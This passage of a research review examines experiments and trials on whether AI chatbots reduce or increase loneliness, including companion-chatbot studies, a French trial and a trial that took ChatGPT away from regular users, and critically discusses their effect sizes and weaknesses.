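Among participants who believed their partner was human, personal questions produced more closeness with the AI characters (an average of 4.48) than with the real students (3.85), a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. With small talk, the real students scored higher, though the difference could have been chance. The AI characters probably did better on personal questions because they revealed more than the students, who had reason to be careful with a stranger. The AI characters' answers contained more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote that way.

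The advantage depended on deception. Participants who were told that their partner was an AI reported an average closeness of 3.72, against 4.17 among those who thought it was human. The gap appeared whether an AI or a student wrote the replies, so some people felt less close to a real student because they took that student for a machine. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also put in less effort, writing about 182 words instead of 198. They still felt closer to their partner as the conversation went on.

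The best-known demonstration of this label effect is an older paper, *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak. They found that AI-written responses made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI, according to USC Marshall, the business school where the three worked. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the researchers labelled both kinds of response truthfully, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. The AI label therefore roughly cancelled out the benefit of the better wording.

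Later experiments have also found the label effect for empathy, medical advice and closeness, so it is well supported, though modest in size. It may shrink or grow as people get used to AI. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 499 people how much empathy they expected from humans and from AI, and the averages were 6.18 and 2.77 on a seven-point scale. Everyone then discussed a bad encounter with the same chatbot, but half believed it was a trained person on a support hotline. Those who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to find it more empathetic than they had expected. Users who come to expect empathy from ChatGPT will no longer be surprised in this way.

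People also seem to want something from a human that ratings of a message do not capture. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that participants given a choice preferred to receive empathy from humans, even though they rated the AI's responses more highly. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people need to know that someone else shares and understands their feelings, and that current AI cannot truly provide this. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but did not test it. A simpler explanation is that people dislike AI and rate it lower for that reason. An experiment with a fifteen-minute exchange cannot settle which is right, or show what happens when a friend remembers a confidence years later and confides in return.

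### Whether less exposure helps people open up

Shi and colleagues argue that people may find it easier to confide in a chatbot because it cannot think badly of them, and Raveendhran and Foulk tested part of this argument. In one of their experiments, 448 people described a recent bad encounter, such as rudeness from a stranger or a quarrel with a colleague, and received one supportive message from either a person or a chatbot running GPT-3.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear of being judged averaged 1.74 with a person and 1.39 with the chatbot, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations.

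That part of the argument held up, but the rest had less support. People who feared judgement less also reported less anxiety and stress, yet the chatbot group as a whole was no better off than the human group on any of the three measures of wellbeing. Perhaps the human messages helped in other ways that made up for this. In two earlier experiments, everyone imagined receiving identical support, and those who believed it came from AI did report feeling better. The researchers also measured how much people opened up by how often they used words for anxiety, anger and sadness, and the rate was about the same with either partner. Each side sent only one message, which left little room to open up, but a later experiment with longer conversations also found no clear difference.

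Kleinert and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Participants revealed more about themselves to the AI characters than to the real students, but these participants thought they were talking to a person, so they had no reason to feel safer with the AI. They probably revealed more because the AI characters had revealed more to them. Telling people that the partner was an AI made no measurable difference to how much they disclosed.

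Evidence on text is also mixed. Sherman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which strangers disclosed more online than face to face, whereas Leckfor and colleagues found that they disclosed less. Older work cited by Raveendhran and Foulk found that people were more willing to give sensitive information to a virtual interviewer than to a human one. Interviews are a special case, because the person answering expects nothing personal in return. Confiding may also help people regardless of who is listening. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which 25 minutes of emotional disclosure benefited people whether they believed their partner was human or AI.

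Feeling safer is a poor guide to which conversation will go better. Bevis and colleagues found that 84% of people would rather write than speak when they expected a disagreement, although speaking led to better understanding. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister and talks to a chatbot because calling her is more daunting may be making a similar mistake. They may be right to avoid the call if she would have been angry or refused to listen. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a relative who was part of the quarrel.

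## Trials that gave people a chatbot

Since 2023, several research teams have given people a chatbot and measured how lonely they were afterwards. They found that loneliness had fallen when they measured it within minutes of a conversation, but weeks later most found no benefit, and the largest trial found harm.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) reports several short experiments with American adults recruited online. In one from 2023, people spent fifteen minutes in one of five ways and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Some talked to a chatbot, a cheerful character called Jessie that ran on a version of GPT-3.

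| How people spent the fifteen minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

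The chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger from the same recruitment site, reached only by text, which is a limited form of human contact. The experiment also doesn't establish that chatbots work better than YouTube. The drop in loneliness after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance, and it differed from the chatbot's by less than four points, which could well be chance in groups this small.

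The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, although the results held up when they included them. Only 37% of those who chatted with the disguised chatbot believed it was human, and the researchers kept only those people from that group in the analysis. These participants were therefore no longer a random group, which may be why they were the loneliest at the start.

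People who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a friendly bot can guess what the researchers hope to see. To avoid this, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people about loneliness only once, after the conversation. Those who had talked to the companion averaged 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had talked to a chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The limited chatbot doesn't seem to have exaggerated the gap by annoying people into feeling lonelier, because loneliness barely changed, from 36.6 to 37.1, when the researchers used it in another experiment.

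That other experiment, with 1,381 people, also included an assistant told to be formal and avoid anything personal. The assistant lowered loneliness by 2.1 points and the companion by 8.7, although both ran on GPT-4. People felt more heard by the companion (71 out of 100, against 25), and in a statistical model this feeling accounted for much of the companion's advantage. But people rated their loneliness and how heard they felt after the same conversation, so anyone who had simply enjoyed it might have given more favorable ratings on both.

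### A week of daily sessions

In April 2024 the same team asked people to talk to a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week. This version ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported its loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the chatbot, loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during the average session, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. Their loneliness ratings after the sessions were also lower than the control group's, and clearly lower on four of the seven days.

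Loneliness fell in every session, but the results suggest that people felt better for a while and then went back to where they had been, rather than becoming steadily less lonely. The gap between the two groups did not widen over the week. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, so people with a chatbot seem to have begun their sessions about as lonely as people without one. Loneliness drifted down in both groups, and the researchers suggest this is perhaps because people can feel cared for when they are asked every day how they feel.

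More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because a chatbot session took twenty minutes, while the control group's survey took less than two. Matching the two groups on age and other characteristics gave similar results. De Freitas and colleagues claim a benefit only over a day and over a week, and say the longer-term effect is an open question.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT by text and by voice

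Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a mode and a kind of conversation:

- **Mode:** text, a neutral and rather professional voice, or an engaging voice with more expression and warmth.
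- **Conversation:** any subject the person liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

The researchers combined the two to form nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

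A revised version of the paper reported no significant effect of the assigned condition on any of the four outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, once the analysis adjusted for time spent. The coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4 where people's starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. One might expect some advantage for spoken chatbots, since people feel closer after hearing each other's voices than after texting.

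There was good reason to doubt the first result, because adjusting for time undoes some of the randomisation. People talked to the chatbot for longer by voice (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one) than by text (4.4 minutes). Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen compared with someone who spoke for the same time, so the adjusted analysis compares different kinds of people.

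People confided more when they typed to the chatbot than when they spoke to it, possibly because they could type without being overheard. Automated classifiers labelled 47% of the typed chatbot's messages empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Part of this difference comes from the separate written instructions given to each voice version.

#### Why the heaviest users were lonelier

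People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less socialising, after the analysis adjusted for each person's starting levels. This finding drew the most concern.

The trial randomly assigned people to type or speak to ChatGPT, but each person chose how long to use it. The link between time spent and loneliness is therefore only a correlation, with the same weaknesses as one from a survey. Average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT for half an hour every evening and also be lonelier by the fourth week. Adjusting for their loneliness on the first day would not remove the effect of the break-up.

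The groups randomly assigned to voice talked for a minute or two longer than the text group but did not end up lonelier. This is some evidence against the idea that extra minutes cause loneliness, but the difference in time was small, and a voice might have helped in some other way that hid the harm.

The researchers also reported that people who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and depended on it more, and that people who had used companion chatbots before the trial were more dependent by the end. They present these findings as leads for future research. They asked about friendship only at the end, so a person might have withdrawn from others first and come to see the chatbot as a friend later.

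#### Why a group without a chatbot matters

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell what would have happened without one. The nine groups would have had the same results whether all nine versions were harmless or all were equally harmful.

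*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a paper on measuring AI's effects on people's lives, notes the same gap. It says few studies examine AI's effect on relationships at all, and cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues as an exception. It also argues that loneliness questionnaires are too narrow, because people who see less of others may become worse at connecting with them long before they feel lonely.

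### A shift in whom people would turn to

The same trial gives stronger evidence that the type of conversation people were assigned affected whether they preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. At the start, most preferred a human. Shi and colleagues report that after a month of personal conversations, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Among people assigned open-ended conversations, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics.

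Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the impersonal group serves as a control. Its members also opened ChatGPT every day for a month, so growing used to the software cannot explain the shift, which apparently came from talking to it about oneself. This supports the first step in Shi and colleagues' theory of path dependence, in which a good experience of confiding in AI makes people more willing to do it again.

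The theory's later steps remain untested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated preference may not match what people do, and the revised analysis found no difference in socialising between the kinds of conversation. A preference may take longer than a month to change behaviour. Or people's answers may have changed simply because they learned that they could discuss their worries with ChatGPT, which they had never thought of doing. Someone can think just as highly of doctors but be less inclined to see one after learning that a pharmacist can answer some medical questions.

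### Comparisons with games, journals and other people

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include people without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups typed alone at a screen, so any difference should have come from the conversation. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

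Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a broader questionnaire on belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

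With about 78 people in each group, a trial that compares final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. This trial would probably have missed a rise or fall in loneliness of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Its result therefore rules out a dramatic change in three weeks but is weak evidence about whether there was a modest one.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on how human the chatbot seemed. People who began with a stronger wish to connect were more likely to attribute feelings, intentions or consciousness to Replika, and those who did so reported that the chatbot had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano suspect that people who treat a chatbot as having a mind carry habits from talking to it into their dealings with other people, and they call the finding a possible cause for concern.

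The trial's own results make this less worrying than it sounds. The people who saw Replika as most human-like mostly thought it had improved their relationships, and their social health scores were no different from anyone else's. They may have believed in a benefit they did not get. The researchers did not control who saw Replika as human-like, so enthusiasm for the chatbot could also explain both that view and the reported benefit. Even among the word-game players, those who thought the game had more of a mind tended to report a bigger effect on their social lives.

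#### A chatbot against a fellow student

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a person. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely, and gave each a daily task on the messaging app Discord for two weeks. One group texted an unfamiliar first-year student chosen at random. Another texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, check in and validate feelings like an ideal friend. A third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

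At the end, only the students who had texted another student reported less loneliness than at the start. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Li thinks students lacked a chance to give something back to Sam, and they did respond with care more often when their partner was human. This would help explain how a chatbot can write more comforting messages than a person and still leave people as lonely as before.

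Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow first-year student, who may attend the same lectures, could become a friend. Of the three groups, the students paired with a person were the most likely to keep up the routine after the trial ended. Li and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

Comparing Sam with journaling is a tougher test than comparing it with doing nothing, because journaling also gives people a daily task and a moment to reflect. But with about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from Sam. The researchers also stress that they found no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

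#### Small or absent effects elsewhere

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, at several universities for six weeks and found a slight benefit. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but a little faster among students with the app, and their sense of belonging also grew a little more. Students with the app used it on about three and a half days a week, although the researchers had asked for only two. The effect on loneliness was very small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.03. With a p-value of 0.038 and several outcomes tested, it could also be a chance result, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

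*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another month-long trial. AI designed to seek a relationship with its users temporarily improved their mood but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

### The French trial

Only the French trial was both large enough to detect a small effect and able to compare a chatbot with ordinary life. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their 12,365 participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, including with any AI they already used.

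The economists registered their plan before starting the trial. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) describes two ways that talking to a chatbot might affect how people felt and two ways it might affect how much they saw each other. The economists said they did not know which effects would be stronger.

| Possible mechanism | What the plan predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Support: talking things through helps | Less loneliness, more satisfaction with life, pleasant conversations | Pleasant conversations, but more loneliness and less satisfaction with life |
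| Rumination: people dwell on their problems | More loneliness and low mood, and for some people less pleasant conversations | More loneliness and low mood |
| Complement: people who cope better see more of others | Fewer meals alone, more meetings with friends and relatives | The opposite |
| Substitution: AI takes the place of company | More meals alone, fewer meetings | More dinners alone and, as Osmonbekov reports, less time with friends and family |

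To estimate the effect, the plan used an equation of this form:

outcome after = α + β × (asked to use AI) + γ × (outcome before) + background characteristics + chance

Here β is the effect of being asked to hold the conversations, estimated by comparing people who started at the same level of, say, loneliness and were alike in age, education and household. The estimate includes everyone the researchers asked, even those who soon gave up. This keeps the two groups comparable, but makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on someone who talked to a chatbot every day.

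The researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd. The trial is therefore strong evidence about the direction of the effect, but the harm to each person can still be slight. The trial's size also helps explain why its result differs from those of Guingrich and Graziano and of Li and colleagues, who found no effect but could not have detected a harm of 0.06 or 0.1 standard deviations.

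Both halves of the sample lived through the same February, so the season is unlikely to explain this result, though it might explain the one in Fang and colleagues' trial. People felt lonelier and also ate dinner alone more often. The finding on dinners is especially useful because it is hard to mistake a dinner alone for one in company, whereas an answer about loneliness depends on how someone reads the question.

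The trial has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they relied on participants to report their own compliance. Most participants had not chosen to confide in a chatbot, and people who choose to may respond differently.

A harder problem is that the treatment group both used a chatbot and was asked to spend time each day on their experiences, feelings and concerns, while the control group did neither. If dwelling on worries every day makes people lonelier, a paper diary might have done the same harm. Li and colleagues' journal group does not settle this, because writing one sentence a day leaves little room for brooding. A third group that wrote about its concerns for as long as the treatment group talked to AI would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on worries.

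The increase in dinners eaten alone is some evidence that brooding isn't the full explanation, though Louis Fréget suspects that brooding could keep people at home. Another possibility, raised in the plan, is that AI takes the user's side in a quarrel and so makes it harder to repair, which could reduce contact even if the conversations were short. When Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from regular ChatGPT users, loneliness fell, which also suggests that AI use has a real effect.

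### How a chatbot can help for an hour and not for a month

The participants in France enjoyed their conversations but finished the month lonelier. The students who texted Sam were in a better mood afterwards but no less lonely after two weeks. In each trial, the same people had these immediate and later results, so the short and long experiments do not necessarily conflict.

Part of the explanation is that the studies used different questions. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment. The UCLA scale measures how *often* people feel left out or lack companionship. Somebody who feels better for an hour each evening and lonely for the rest of the day can truthfully report a large improvement on the first question and none on the second.

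Losing human contact can also cancel out the relief a chatbot gives. Suppose a chat lowers a woman's loneliness by six points for three hours of a sixteen-hour waking day, an average reduction of about 1.1 points over the day. If the habit also means that she sees a friend less often, and this raises her loneliness by two points all day, she ends up about 0.9 points lonelier. She would still feel better after every conversation, and would have good reason to tell a researcher that the chatbot helps. If the habit did not reduce her time with other people, her loneliness would fall by the full 1.1 points, but a trial of a hundred people would be unlikely to detect so small a change.

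Novelty may add to the early benefit. In the week-long experiment, loneliness fell most sharply in the first session. A fifteen-minute experiment includes only a first session, so it measures a chatbot's effect when it is largest.

Friends who talk every day, by contrast, learn about each other, come to owe each other small favours and may arrange to meet, so later conversations can offer something the first could not. The chatbot in the week-long experiment also remembered what people had told it, but its advantage over the control group was no larger at the end of the week than at the beginning.

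The balance should be most favourable for people with little company to lose. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, told UBC Psychology that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older people talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Loneliness also fell over time in the control groups of the week-long experiment and the Flourish trial, so the pilot's result is convincing only if loneliness fell less among similar people outside the programme.

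## A trial that took AI assistants away

Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants that people already used, whereas Fang and colleagues and the economists in France asked people to hold chatbot conversations every day. Giving people a chatbot measures how they respond to something new. It cannot show much about someone who has been asking ChatGPT about recipes, travel plans and work problems since 2023, because any conversations with people that it replaced stopped long ago. Blocking the assistant tests whether those conversations start again.

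Dora Zhao, the Stanford doctoral student who led the trial, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many experiments had covered what happens when people start using AI, so her team wanted to study sustained use. They were also interested in mundane tasks, since companionship is a small part of what people do with assistants. Studying existing users is also more practical, because as more people take up AI, researchers will struggle to find anyone who doesn't already use it. One of Zhao's co-authors, Robert Kraut, had the same problem in the 1990s, when his team tried to run an experiment with free internet service.

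### Paying people to leave Facebook

The method comes from research on social media. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week.

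Everyone in the trial stops using AI assistants, and the groups differ only in how long they stop and how much they are paid. Having the control group take a short break makes participants less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want, and may keep some from losing interest and dropping out.

Leaving Facebook improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. When they analysed the same data as if there had been no experiment, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the opposite sign.

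Two other results are useful for judging a trial of AI. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on apps overall, because most of the freed time went to other apps. An earlier trial that relied on people's own accounts of their time found a larger shift to offline activities. Seven earlier trials, none with more than 2,000 people, found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, nearly twice the Facebook figure.

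### Fourteen days or one

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues enrolled 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. They balanced the groups on how heavily and for how long people had used ChatGPT. Participants earned $80 for keeping to the fourteen-day break or $5.71 for keeping to the one-day break.

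A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. It could not detect other assistants used on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report that use. Among those who finished the two weeks, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

In the trial, 84.4% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, but about four in five had also used AI socially at some point. The trial therefore mainly tests whether using AI for ordinary tasks displaces human contact, though the main results also include any benefit people got from giving up occasional personal conversations with AI.

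Participants filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale once before the break and four times during it. The main estimate compares how much each group changed:

effect = (change in the fourteen-day group − change in the one-day group) ÷ standard deviation at the start

### What changed

The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The last column is based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

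| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | p-value | Someone at the 50th percentile would move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 | 0.028 | 46th |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 | 54th |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 | 57th |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 | 56th |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 | 55th |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 | 55th |
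| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 | 48th |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 | 43rd |

People assigned to the long break, two weeks without AI, became slightly less lonely than the controls and saw others more often. These estimates include those who used AI anyway. If only the 81% who kept to the break benefited, the effect on their loneliness was closer to 0.12 standard deviations. The loneliness result is consistent with the French trial, where adding AI conversations made people lonelier.

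People who lost their assistants saw more of others and did not work measurably longer, which counts against the idea that assistants free up time for company. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the trial did not establish whether the amount or quality of their work changed, so some may have worked the same hours and finished less.

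Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly either, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement in mood was 0.076 standard deviations (p = 0.294), which is compatible with anything from a slight worsening to more than three times the benefit of leaving Facebook.

### Did people spend more time socialising?

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the break significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but their results are less definite. Averaged over the fortnight, the difference between the groups was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.077). The gap did widen significantly as the days passed (p < 0.001).

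The trend coefficient for time spent socialising was 0.024. If that is the increase per day, the gap between the groups grew by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, from about zero at the start to more than twice its average by the end. This would make sense if people needed time to rearrange their lives, since a dinner can take several days to set up. The gap in the number of daily interactions also grew over the fortnight, and unlike the gap in time spent socialising, it was statistically significant on average. A gap can also widen because the control group is changing, or because different people answer the later surveys.

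### Where the extra contact came from

At the end of the fortnight, the researchers asked the long-break group how their social interactions had changed, and used a language model to sort the answers into themes. About 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions. Some themes came up repeatedly:

- 18.8% had sought out more interaction, for example by staying longer in conversations.
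- 9.2% had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.
- 8.5% felt more present or genuine when they talked to people.
- 7.7% had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. They asked relatives for recipes, for instance, or brainstormed with colleagues.

The last group is the clearest sign of direct displacement, but it included only around twenty people, if everybody who finished the fortnight answered. They could not plausibly account for the whole effect. For them alone to lower the average by 0.10 standard deviations, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations, or 13 points on the UCLA scale if its standard deviation is ten. Either more people asked others for help than mentioned it, or much of the benefit came from something else.

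Zhao and colleagues looked for that route with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

indirect effect = (effect of the break on socialising) × (link between socialising and later loneliness)

The researchers measured socialising one week into the break and loneliness at the end. The break's indirect effect on loneliness was −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising and −0.054 through satisfaction with social interactions. People were randomly assigned to take the break but not to socialise more, so the link between socialising and loneliness is only a correlation. Someone who already felt less lonely after a week may have gone out more for that reason. The analysis was exploratory, and the range of uncertainty for time spent socialising only just excluded zero (−0.057 to −0.001).

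The trial surveyed only the users, so it missed any benefit to the colleagues and relatives they turned to. Since the researchers took AI away from individuals, most of the participants' friends and colleagues could presumably keep using it. If a whole office gave up its assistants, people might ask each other for help much more often.

### Longer-standing users gained more, but heavier users did not

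The break reduced loneliness more among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older (interaction coefficient −0.109, p = 0.021). The reduction did not vary significantly with how many minutes a day people had spent with AI (0.002, p = 0.965).

This fits poorly with the theory that agents simply take time from people, since someone who gives up two hours a day should then gain more than someone who gives up twenty minutes. It fits better with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, so that losing it changes more of what they do. For example, someone may ask ChatGPT only five short questions a day, but have forgotten that they used to ask a brother-in-law.

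There are more mundane explanations. People were not randomly assigned to open accounts early, so early users may differ from later ones in their age, jobs or friendships. People also estimated their own daily use, and *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* calls people's estimates of their phone use notoriously unreliable. If their estimates of AI use are equally poor, the errors could have hidden a real difference between light and heavy users.

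### Two weeks after AI came back

At the follow-up, the long-break group was still less lonely than the controls, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been apparent when the break ended. The larger loneliness figure does not show that the benefit grew, because it comes from a different statistical model and a smaller group of people, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap heavily.

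It is not obvious why an effect of removing AI would last after people got it back. The long-break group reported spending less time on AI than the controls did, by 0.43 standard deviations, so some of them may have partly continued the break. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The long-break group may have used ChatGPT as much as the controls while thinking they had cut down. A more encouraging possibility is that they kept up contacts they had revived during the fortnight.

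About 29% of the original participants did not answer the follow-up, and the share was higher in the control group (34%) than in the long-break group (24%). The follow-up result is therefore less reliable than the one from the two weeks of the trial.

### Reasons for doubt

The paper was published on 18 November 2026, and by early December nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique. But its weaknesses are fairly clear from the design.

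Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, were paid for it, and reported their own loneliness and social contact. The control group's one-day break makes the purpose harder to guess, but someone ten days into a two-week break from ChatGPT may well suspect that the researchers expect an improvement. But people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported a better mood too, and the participants did not. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, though it had no role in the design or analysis and is unlikely to have wanted this result.

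Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. The one-day break should have kept the two groups equally interested, but 85.9% of the long-break group finished the fortnight and only 74.3% of the controls did, perhaps because the controls had much less money at stake. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, the gap in completion was about two percentage points. If the controls who left were doing better than those who stayed, the trial would overestimate both the control group's loneliness and the benefit of the break. But dropout would have to be very selective to explain the whole result. By a rough calculation, the 37 or so extra people missing from the control group would need to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the controls who stayed.

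The effect is also small for a trial of this size. Dolan notes that the researchers planned to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations and found one of 0.10. Measuring people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than the plan implied, but its uncertainty range is still about 0.01 to 0.19, so only an estimate of roughly 0.09 or more would be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial like this could find a significant result only by overestimating the effect, as the early trials of quitting social media may have done. The researchers also changed their main statistical method after registering their plan. They report that the original method, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

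The sample was also selective. People who could not do their jobs without AI would probably have refused $40 a week to give it up, so the trial shows little about those who depend on assistants most.

Finally, people in the AI trial may have benefited from less screen time rather than from less AI in particular. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, a German trial, people who gave up their smartphones for a week, or used them for an hour less each day, reported more satisfaction with life and less depression and anxiety. In *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, cutting phone use by an hour a day for two weeks improved mental health more than half an hour of extra exercise a day. Participants in the AI trial who mentioned fewer distractions may have had a similar experience.

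Two results make reduced screen time a less likely explanation. Those phone trials improved depression and anxiety, while the AI break improved loneliness but not mood. The people who had spent longest with AI each day also did not gain the most, as they should have if screen time were the cause. Screen time may not have fallen much anyway, since someone who cannot ask ChatGPT for a recipe can still look one up on a website. Blocking a different kind of site for the control group, such as news or shopping, would show whether AI matters more than other uses of a screen.

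## Surveys that followed chatbot users over time

None of the trials that gave people a chatbot lasted longer than six weeks, but about half of the 1,182 Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey had been on the platform for more than a year. Surveys can follow such users for as long as they keep answering, and can cover apps that people chose themselves. But researchers don't assign survey participants to use a chatbot more or less, so they have to infer from the answers whether the chatbot changed anything.

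### Attachment among heavy ChatGPT users

AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Jason Phang of OpenAI and colleagues of how people used ChatGPT emotionally. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional content. They also surveyed 4,076 users about their feelings towards ChatGPT, and compared "power users" with a control group of more ordinary users. The power users sent about four times as many messages on average and were much more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

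AI Frontiers also reports that the tenth of users who spent the most time on ChatGPT were more than twice as likely as the tenth who spent the least to seek emotional support from it, and almost three times as likely to feel distress if it was unavailable. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying percentages, since "three times as likely" could mean 30% against 10% or 3% against 1%.

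The article treats this research and the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues as one study, but *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes two separate papers. The finding that heavy users were lonelier and socialised less comes from the trial, in which people chose how long to use ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues' survey was about people's attachment to ChatGPT. People who like a product tend to use it more, so a link between attachment and heavy use is unsurprising and doesn't show that either leads to loneliness.

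### Who fared worse on Character.AI

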